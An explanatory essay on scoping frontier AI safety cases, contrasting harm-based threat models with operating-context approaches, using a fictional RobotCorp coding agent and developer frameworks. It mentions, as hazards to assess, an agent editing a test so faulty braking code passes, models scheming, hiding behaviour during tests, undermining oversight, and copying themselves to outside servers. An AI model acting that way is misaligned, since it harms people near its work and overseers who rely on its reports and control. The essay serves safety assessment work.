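# Scoping frontier AI safety arguments by threat model or by operating context

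## What a safety case claims and what sets its scope

A claim that an AI model is safe enough to release is incomplete unless the developer specifies what the model is safe against and where it will be used. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to make such claims in safety cases, a format taken from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a specified operational context. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context, and the defence standard that both cite ties it to an application and an environment. None of these definitions allows a claim that a system is safe for every use in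 every setting.

Normally the developer writes the safety case before a decision such as a launch, somebody else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Test results alone are not enough, because the case must also explain why they show that the risk is acceptable. The format developed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt regulation by fixed design rules. Critics think it breeds false confidence, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

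### Claims, arguments and evidence

The single statement that the whole case exists to establish is its top-level claim. Authors often lay out the support for it in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from the firm that developed the notation, a claim is a statement that readers can judge true or false. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as a test report, and the argument explains how the author gets from one to the other. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through a cyber-attack example that boils down to three lines:

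- Claim: the model cannot help a technical non-expert find weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure.
- Argument: a set of test tasks stands in for the real work, so a model that fails them would be of little help with it.
- Evidence: the model's results on those tasks, which fall short of a junior security specialist's score.

A full case is a hierarchy of many such triples. Claims near the top tend to be too vague to test, so authors break them into narrower sub-claims until evidence can settle each one.

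Most of the difficulty is in the middle line. Failure on a test is evidence about attacks on a power grid only if the test resembles the work of attacking one. Safety cases include this condition as a separate side-claim, a supporting claim that a step in the argument is legitimate. Another common side-claim is that a list is complete, such as a list of the ways harm could happen.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may be false or its evidence insufficient. Goemans and colleagues include one against their own test tasks, which is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly at. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, hold in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that every defeater in a finished case must have been refuted or openly accepted as a remaining risk.

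### Hazard, risk, threat

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an autopilot that pitches an aircraft's nose down without being commanded to. Engineers look for hazards in the system and its surroundings together, because the same movement is far more dangerous near the ground than at cruising altitude. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a risk threshold has to specify both. In a sample threshold from Buhl and colleagues, risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year.

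The term "threat" comes from security work, where it means an actor in a system's surroundings and how that actor could do damage. Frontier AI developers extend it to harms that a model might cause by itself.

In the engineering usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. The two often overlap, as when an intruder takes over a controller (a security failure) and the controller then injures somebody (a safety failure). AI researchers mostly use "safety" for both, which is harmless in conversation but can obscure which of the two a developer has argued for.

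### Why general-purpose models make scope hard

The designer of an autopilot knows roughly the airframe, weather and trained crew it will have to work with. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build their products, typically doesn't know which applications will contain it or which other components will be there to catch its errors. The application developers do know, so on this view much of the hazard analysis falls to them.

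Buhl and colleagues also note that companies release these models widely for open-ended use, and that nobody can assess every risk scenario one by one. They suggest that developers may have to limit their safety cases to particular applications unless assessment methods improve enough to support a broad release. They would prefer that the methods improve, because a wider scope lets more people put a system to good use.

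"The model" is the trained network, while "the system" also includes everything people have built around it: the scaffold (software that lets a model call tools and work through a task in steps), its permissions, any memory or filters, and often the staff who check its output. Goemans and colleagues note that tools and scaffolding can dramatically improve a model's performance, so a test of the bare network may understate the danger. It may also overstate the danger, because a filter or an alert reviewer may stop the network's errors.

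### Five parts of scope

A claim's scope can fix the system, the harm and its severity, the actors, the operating context, and the period of validity.

The system is everything the case covers, specified down to the version and attached software. The case must name the harm and set a threshold for it. The actors are the people whose conduct could cause the harm, or the model itself where nobody intends any harm. The operating context includes the uses, users, connected systems, safeguards and conditions under which the system will run. The period covered by a claim may end on a set date or when something changes. Buhl and colleagues want each case to list the changes it allows, such as further training or wider access, and those that require a new case. Their sample case includes a buffer for one year's expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding. Once gains have used up the buffer,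 the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues place the harm among a safety case's objectives, separate from its scope. There is good reason to treat it as part of scope too, because specifying a harm narrows what a claim covers, as specifying an operating context does.

A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows how much a broad claim can leave undefined. Its top-level claim was that a model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team under Stephen Barrett, found gaps in all five parts. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the network or also its scaffold, memory and tools. They found no definition of severe harm, so they used their own: losses above $1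 billion, more than 100 deaths, or casualties in the thousands. It was also unclear whether the actors included people who misused the model. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable criterion for doing so. During that time, the company would be working to add some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on.

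Some of this is a drafting problem that DeepMind could have fixed with a few more sentences. The operating context is harder to specify, because a developer that plans to sell a model to anyone can't describe every workplace where it will be used.

### One coding model, two claims

Suppose that a company has built a model that writes software, and that two top-level claims about it are on the table.

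Claim A is that the model does not raise a technical non-expert's ability to attack critical infrastructure to that of a more skilled attacker, defined as a cybersecurity apprentice. The claim comes from Goemans and colleagues' template, in which a risk model consists of a threat actor, a route to harm and a target.

Claim B is that the model, working as a coding assistant at the fictional robotics firm RobotCorp, does not lead to injuries through faulty product code. RobotCorp comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The firm builds robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories, and its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply.

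| Part of scope | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model, with such tools and tuning as the attacker could add | One configuration (model version, scaffold, permissions), with RobotCorp's code checks and the physical limits on its robots |
| Harm and severity | Finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure at apprentice level or above | A death, or more than one injury, through faulty robot code |
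| Actors | A technical non-expert with hostile aims | The coding agent itself, through error or through covert pursuit of its own aims |
| Operating context | Left open | RobotCorp's product development team, and the sites where its robots work beside people |
| Period of validity | No end date; new kinds of attack reopen the case | Three months; any change of configuration requires fresh validation |

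Claim A is threat-scoped because it is limited to a named harm but not to particular uses. A context-scoped claim is limited to a defined use and environment, and aims to cover every significant hazard there. Claim B is limited in this way but covers only one of those hazards. Barrett and colleagues' full top-level claim also covers any loss above $10 million and any harm the agent causes by acting directly on the firm's own systems.

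Neither claim implies the other. A model that is useless to an attacker may still write a braking routine that fails, and a model with strong hacking skills may work for RobotCorp without hurting anyone if the checks on its code and the limits on the robots hold. Claim B is about safety in the engineers' vocabulary, while claim A describes a security problem for whoever runs the power grid, even though the model's developer would call it a safety problem.

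Claim A leaves open nearly everything about how the model is used. Goemans and colleagues say that a real case should specify whether release is staged or global, and whether users reach the model through the developer's servers or receive a copy of it. Once copies are in circulation, nobody can effectively withdraw the model. The claim also leaves gaps within cyber-attack. A measure of skill does not capture whether a model lets attackers strike more often or at a larger scale, which Goemans and colleagues list as future work. In their template, the claim sits three levels below the statement that the system as a whole is safe. Reaching that statement requires a side-claim that the developer has identified all the major kinds of risk, and that risks which are acceptable individually remain acceptable in total. They leave that side-claim outside their template.

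Claim B gives no assurance to any other customer, or even to RobotCorp's accountants if they start using the same model. The claim expires after three months, but RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code, so a robot that injures people five years later still counts against the claim.

Barrett and colleagues' full claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over the three months stays below 1 in 10,000. They divide this allowance among three causes, with 1 in 20,000 for malicious people, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for its scheming (the covert pursuit of its own aims). Adding these shares relies on a side-claim that every harmful scenario falls under exactly one cause. A scenario that falls under no cause would invalidate the bound, whereas counting one twice would only overstate the risk. Barrett and colleagues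 list as a defeater that they have not yet tried their sorting rule on mixed cases.

Barrett and colleagues admit that they have no derivation for the figure. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every quarter, it would be allowing a risk of roughly 1 in 2,500 per year. That is about 4,000 times the frequency in Buhl and colleagues' sample threshold, and it applies to harm starting at one death instead of a thousand. Most of the evidence for Barrett and colleagues' case has still to be gathered. They present the case as grounds for funding further work, and a decision to deploy the agent would come later.

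RobotCorp's team first proposed approving the model for general use throughout the company, with DeepMind's published case as support. When the team found objections to that case that it could not answer, it narrowed the proposal to one kind of agent in one department, and then began tracing how harm could reach people.

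## Operating context: what safety engineers want defined, and why

To trace how harm could reach people, RobotCorp's team had to know where the coding agent would work and what its code would control. Safety engineers won't call a system safe or unsafe until both points are settled. One of their most cited definitions of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for companies that supply Britain's armed forces. Earlier issues required a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The current issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), drops the word "operating" but still refers to both the application and the environment.

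The application is what people use the system for. The standard's glossary defines the operating environment as all the external conditions acting on the system at a given moment, whether natural, such as heat, or created by people and machines, such as radio interference. Staff and procedures can be part of the system, so a truck with a half-trained crew is a different system from the same truck with an experienced crew.

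### How engineers write the context down

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is the international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases. It defines a claim as holding for a stated period and under stated conditions, and it counts explicit assumptions as part of a case.

Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, puts each claim in a rectangle and attaches its context in a separate box. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains, states, "Claims can only be asserted to be true in a specified context." The context also applies to everything beneath the claim it is attached to. If the context box on RobotCorp's top claim names factories where robots work beside people, a test report on a robot inside a safety cage can't support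 any claim lower down without a further argument that the cage made no difference.

Assumptions have their own symbol, an oval marked with an A. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and the claim holds only if the assumption is true. One example in the SCSC standard is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. A reviewer should probably not accept that as an assumption, since finding the hazards is much of the work. More modest assumptions are useful. The Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests them for systems that affect one another, so that a case might argue that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. In Adelard's account of the notation, an assumption can also mark a point that another party has to deal with. For RobotCorp, that might be the training a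 factory owner gives to maintenance staff.

### The operational design domain

Developers of self-driving cars needed to describe operating context in more detail than a box on a diagram allows, so they use an operational design domain (ODD). This is a written list of the conditions in which a driving system's designers intend it to work properly, such as road layout, speed limits and weather.

Suppose a car has driven a million miles on dry highways without a crash. The traffic beside it moved in one direction, pedestrians rarely crossed, and the lane markings were easy to see. On a snowy city street, the markings may be hidden, people step out from between parked cars, and braking takes longer. The highway record can't show whether the car would cope with these conditions, however many miles it covers, because it contains no examples of them.

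Smaller moves raise the same problem. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of moving a car from France to Germany. The developer would have to ask whether the road signs differ and whether signs that look the same mean the same thing. The size of the signs matters too, because a camera has to be closer to read a smaller sign, which leaves the car less time to react.

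### What a defined context is for

Safety engineers use a written operating context in a safety case to find hazards, estimate how often people will be exposed to them, state assumptions that somebody can check, and notice when a change has invalidated the case.

Operating context matters most obviously for finding hazards. McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance workers, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. Nobody could work out these precautions from the robot's blueprints alone. A note in Defence Standard 00-56 likewise warns that a full hazard analysis requires knowledge of the broader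 context.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can send a patient's blood pressure dangerously high or low. The researchers found that the software would have made such changes in 35% of cases, against 3% for the doctors who had treated the same patients. They then changed the software's inputs, added a penalty for large changes in dose and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. They could recognize these jumps in the software's output as a hazard, and train it to avoid them, because they knew the output was a drug dose.

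Exposure matters because the probability of a harm depends partly on the surroundings. Suppose a car's lane detection fails once in every 1,000 hours of heavy rain and never in other weather. The car will fail on average once in 100,000 driving hours where heavy rain falls 1% of the time, but once in 10,000 where it falls 10% of the time. McDermid and colleagues raise the same issue when they compare AI models with conventional engineering. Engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, have succeeded in tests at rates in the tens of percent. Although this rate is much higher, they don't call it unacceptable, because acceptability depends on the context of use, which developers' frameworks largely leave out.

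The third job, stating assumptions, is partly paperwork between companies. Defence Standard 00-56 requires a supplier to record what it assumes about neighbouring systems and what others may assume about its own product, such as the strongest electromagnetic field it will meet or the delay in the data it passes on. A technician can measure both, but assumptions about people need checking too. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how intensive-care staff give drugs by infusion. Under the written procedure, nurses must wait for a prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to go ahead and write the order later. An AI tool that required a prescription in the electronic record would get in their way. Its designers can find this out by watching the ward, provided they have written down what they expect to see. The Ministry of Defence admits that suppliers can foresee only some of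 the ways customers will use a product, and that recording assumptions won't catch everything.

Finally, a recorded context lets people compare a new situation with the original one. Under the defence standard, the officers who operate a piece of equipment start from the case made when the ministry bought it, and may write their own operating case where their circumstances differ. They can't identify the differences if the original case never described its circumstances. The problem is worse for software than for most equipment. A new use of a model is harder to notice than a new version, because the version number and the file stay the same.

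### Khlaaf's argument about general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, applied this reasoning to general-purpose AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), when GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion were typical examples. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026.

Many AI researchers treat a system as safe if it does what people want, which they call alignment. To Khlaaf, what people want is a requirement like any other, and safety work begins by asking what harm the system could do while meeting it. In one of her examples, a self-driving car has a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement has to take other road users into account. The car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling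 at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

Nobody has defined the conditions in which a general model will operate. Khlaaf writes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering its operating conditions. This has made risk assessment "intractable" for general models, because they have so many applications, each with its own risks. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, she points to aviation, where regulators certify particular designs and have no standard way to approve "generic" vehicles for every purpose. She argues that assessors should carry out a risk assessment for each intended use, and that it would go against established safety practice to suppose they must first work out how to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks.

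The aviation comparison is a little loose, because a given version of a model is as much a particular design as a given airliner is. The airliner also has a settled purpose, which the model lacks, and regulators can work out from that purpose what the airliner must withstand. The gap Khlaaf identified therefore remains, but it is in the use rather than the design.

She also objects to borrowing threat models from computer security, where they are used to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An analyst using them would look for an intruder who could steal a hospital's records, but would have little reason to look for a triage program that sends the wrong patient home. Security specialists may also rank weaknesses with a scoring scheme such as DREAD, whose scores critics consider subjective. Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as part of a broader safety assessment,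 since an attack can be one cause of a hazard. Her objection applies only partly to frontier developers' threat models, which mostly concern harm to the outside world.

The weak point in her proposal is that the paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood, even though each hazard gets a risk rating. Her reason is that the designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns, so they can't determine its failure rate from the design. An ODD like hers is therefore a good tool for finding hazards but much less helpful for estimating exposure.

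### Claim B in Khlaaf's categories

Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories: the application or domain, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system or interface through which a hazard arises or spreads), protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. An assessor goes through the categories in combination and records an entry under each for every hazard. In one of her worked examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because the training data under-represented some groups of patients. The domain is human health, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race.

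The entries below illustrate one way to fill in RobotCorp's claim B, that the coding agent will not lead to injuries through faulty product code.

| Category | Entry for claim B | A hazard it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Control software for robots that share a workspace with people | Code reuses a speed limit that was fine for a caged robot |
| Users and agents | Engineers who instruct the agent, reviewers who approve its code, factory and maintenance workers | A reviewer approves changes faster than anyone could read them |
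| Vector | The code repository, build tools, software updates and the robots' sensors | An invalid number reaches the speed setting and an arm accelerates |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability or pregnancy among people near the robots | Code that detects standing adults misses a wheelchair user |
| Assets | Source code, tests, passwords and the robots themselves | The agent edits a test so that a faulty braking routine passes |

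The invalid number comes from another of Khlaaf's examples, in which a calculation error removes a self-driving car's speed limit. Most of these hazards would probably not appear on a list of dangerous capabilities, because an agent can cause them just by making a small error in ordinary work, in a setting where small errors injure people.

The category for people requires a developer to decide what role they play, which is otherwise easy to leave undecided. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" might play, including correcting the system, slowing it down and being accountable for the result. RobotCorp would have to choose which of these it wants from its code reviewers, because a reviewer whose real function is to take responsibility may not catch many bugs.

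The categories cover physical surroundings less well. Lighting, floor conditions and the weight a robot carries don't fit naturally into any of them, although a driving ODD would begin with such conditions. Khlaaf encourages users to add categories, and RobotCorp would need to. If its accountants wanted to use the same agent, the company would need a new table, because almost every entry would change.

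### The York case for context

The most developed attempt to fit general-purpose models into context-based safety engineering is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from Habli and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. They propose a stack of connected arguments, with the ethics of using the system at the top, the safety of the whole system below that, and the safety of any AI model inside it at the bottom. The system's requirements determine what the model has to achieve.

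In the safety engineers' example of a satellite that detects wildfires, a missed fire delays the response and a false alarm sends crews to the wrong place. The engineers derive three requirements from these hazards. The service must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, recognise 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images of the area of interest, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A score on a general image-recognition test couldn't replace any of these figures.

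The system argument has two branches, one to show that the system is safe within its defined operating context and another to show that it remains safe outside it. For a self-driving car whose operating context excludes snow, the second branch might rest on the car's ability to detect snow and pull over. This standard is more demanding than listing the conditions of use, because a list doesn't protect people nearby when the system operates outside those conditions.

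Habli and colleagues think safety claims about general-purpose models conflict with long-established safety practice, because developers rarely specify an operating context. They think context matters even for biological weapons, because a model's knowledge can cause that harm only if someone has hostile aims and the resources to act on it. The harm therefore depends on society as well as on the model.

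But McDermid and colleagues concede that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They would have developers show, with high confidence, that a model does not behave in such ways. They wouldn't call the result "safe", because they keep that word for the assessment that follows once somebody has chosen a use. They compare these dangers to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks", single failures with far-reaching effects. When an engine bursts, for instance, fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

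People who hold that safety depends on context still see a place for claims about the model alone. York researchers have not yet supplied a working connection between those claims and claims about a particular context. McDermid and colleagues describe translating general model failures into hazards in a particular setting as a research problem, and Habli and colleagues say there is an urgent need for case studies on actual AI systems.

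### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought the case for context to a much wider audience with *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be asked or answered about a model alone. They compare a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things.

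Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that urges the recipient to open a link or an attachment. The malicious content is in the linked page or attached file, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all, including marketing emails. They find the same pattern in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary bioengineering, and in disinformation, where an accurate news summary can mislead when given a false frame. They cite social media research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

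They therefore conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links already do this for phishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their argument. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without a person's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. Developers can still block all nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefit often outweighs the drawbacks, which would not be true of blocking all emails. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse, and expect it to apply less strongly to many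 other failures.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment. He wrote that finding the right place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The ban on nude images supports his side because it is built into the model and works without any knowledge of context, though it has a drawback that some developers will accept. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that aligning models has value, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. However, O'Keefe's summary is about where to put safeguards, and it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that a safety question has no clear meaning until somebody specifies a context.

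That claim is strongest against reliance on refusals. In all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples, the model can do the task but can't tell a good request from a bad one. If a model couldn't produce a working cyber-attack for anybody, it wouldn't matter what an attacker hid from it. Whether a model has a given skill has to be tested, and the answer changes from one model to the next. Their remark that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet concerned what models added in early 2024, and it doesn't establish what later models add. The phishing argument still applies to more capable models, because they too see only what the attacker chooses to show them.

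### Can a model for everything have an ODD?

An obvious objection to defining an operating context is that a general-purpose model, unlike a car, has no single use. Its users keep finding new ones, so it seems to have no domain that anyone could write down.

The complaint is mistaken because an ODD records where the developer is prepared to vouch for a system, even if the system can operate elsewhere. A self-driving car can physically drive onto a snowy street even if its ODD excludes snow. A model's developer can choose a similar limit, as RobotCorp did when it narrowed its proposal to one department, so when a model has no ODD, it is usually because nobody has chosen one.

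Covering many uses in this way would take a lot of work, though. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 application areas, from conservation to law, and each contains many uses that would need separate assessments. Even if the companies that build products on a model did much of that work, the developer would still owe them information about the model, as any parts supplier does to the manufacturers that use its parts.

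A public chatbot is a harder case, because no such company stands between the developer and the user. One person might ask it about a child's medicine and the next might ask it to check a wiring diagram. The developer could list the most common uses and assess those, which would be much better than nothing, but many uses would remain unassessed. The safety argument would then depend heavily on the second branch of the York argument, which covers safety outside the defined context. Unlike a car, which can measure the weather, a chatbot has to rely on what users tell it about where they are and what they are doing.

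Some of those users will lie. RobotCorp can forbid the use of its agent in the accounts department, and most of its staff will follow the rule. But an operational design domain (ODD) won't restrain a person who wants to build a weapon, so a developer worried about that person will want a claim that holds even if people don't use the model as agreed.

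## Threat models: how frontier developers bound their claims

If a safety claim covers every use of a model, it needs some other limit, and frontier developers usually limit it to particular harms. They describe each harm in a threat model, which sets out who or what could cause the harm, how, and who would be affected. This meaning of "threat model" is broader than the computer-security sense that Khlaaf objected to.

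Developers don't always keep to this meaning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains how it manages catastrophic risk in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the introduction, it defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", but it later uses the term to mean the catastrophic risks themselves. The narrower meaning is more useful because it distinguishes a threat model from a harm category, a capability threshold and a hazardous event.

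A harm category can contain more than one threat model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with little more than an undergraduate science degree make a known kind of weapon. In the second, a well-funded team develops a new kind. The two groups need different help, so a test of whether a model can assist a beginner is poor evidence about whether it could replace a leading specialist.

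A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes stronger precautions, or thinks the whole industry should. Developers choose thresholds with a threat model in mind, but the two don't always match. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research ability. It still published a report on the threat of sabotage by the model, because ruling out that a model had reached the threshold had come to depend on more subjective judgements than it liked. In May it rewrote its threshold for new weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

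A hazardous event is a single event that can cause harm, such as a robot arm speeding up beside a worker. A threat model usually describes a sequence of several. One route to catastrophe in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 begins with a hazardous event in which the model copies itself to an outside server. Anthropic thought this route less likely to lead to catastrophe than most of the others, because the model would still have to keep itself running and then do something very harmful.

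### Anthropic's four threats

Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds, each with its own threat.

| Threat | Who or what causes the harm | Severity required |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs, using the model in place of a world-leading specialist | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
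| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | The model itself, where people rely on it heavily and give it wide access to sensitive assets | Irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research and development | Whoever controls AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or the AI itself | Threats to international security, or rapid disruption of the global balance of power |

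None of these entries includes a number of deaths or a sum of money. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A reader can't tell from this whether a chemical attack that killed 500 people would count.

Anthropic was a little more exact in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series it has promised to publish every three to six months. The report gave priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3% or from 0.2% to 0.3%. But there is no agreed figure for the baseline likelihood, so it would be hard to show whether a particular act of sabotage had met this threshold.

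The limits have also changed. In February, Anthropic described the threat from new weapons as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, the threshold had dropped to anything comparable to COVID-19. But Anthropic had also narrowed the route to harm, considering only whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering no others. Both changes matter when comparing a February rating with an August one.

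The rest of the scope is unusually wide. The February report covers all of Anthropic's activities, including models that it runs only internally. Under the July policy, each report must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic can attempt something like a single safety case for the whole company because its list of harms is so short. A robotics company's safety case for everything it makes would be unmanageable if it had to cover every hazard.

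For each threat, the policy also sets out what a developer should be able to argue. For known weapons, the argument is roughly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model. For automated research, the argument has to hold against state-backed groups and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unconditionally while competitors do not.

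Even the simplest of these arguments depends on how some of the operating context is interpreted, such as what counts as a product. It is unclear whether a platform for contractors does, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that went unprotected for 11 months.

### Other developers, and the law

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI develops a threat model for each category and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.

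OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had become the first to reach a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

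Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. The September 2025 version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment, where the concern is that a model could undermine human control. The framework gives no casualty figure for severe harm, and the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had to supply their own definition of the term.

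These lists overlap but don't match. Claim A, that a model doesn't turn a non-expert into a capable attacker of critical infrastructure, falls under cyber-attack, a category that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track but that isn't one of Anthropic's four threats. Mowshowitz finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyber-attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does study criminal use of its models for hacking, but outside this policy. Still, two developers could each report a low risk under their own frameworks and mean different harms.

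Regulators have set scope in much the same way. Developers can sign the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Signatories define for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

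California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more precise and narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
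- carrying out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law's threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than OpenAI's, which is in the thousands, and probably far lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic handles the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. An accident that injured 60 people because of an ordinary programming error might meet the law's severity test but still fall outside the definition, because none of the listed conduct caused it.

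Both schemes require some information about context. The European Code requires signatories to describe how people have used a model and are expected to use it. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. Unlike an ODD, the description of use does not limit what the developer has to argue about in either scheme.

### Why developers start from the harm

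One practical reason developers leave the context open is that they don't know what people will do with a general-purpose model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it expected substantial use by the public, major governments and large technology companies, including rival AI developers. It acknowledged that it knew less about exactly how they would use the model than about its own use.

Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper sketches a short safety case under these conditions. The sketch gives open-ended deployment as the operating context and claims only that the model lacks catastrophic capabilities. This formally satisfies the rule that a claim must have a context, but the context excludes nothing, so an engineer couldn't use it to find a hazard or estimate how many people are exposed to one. Only the list of catastrophic capabilities limits the claim. The sketch makes this clear, which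 is an advantage over a case that never mentions context.

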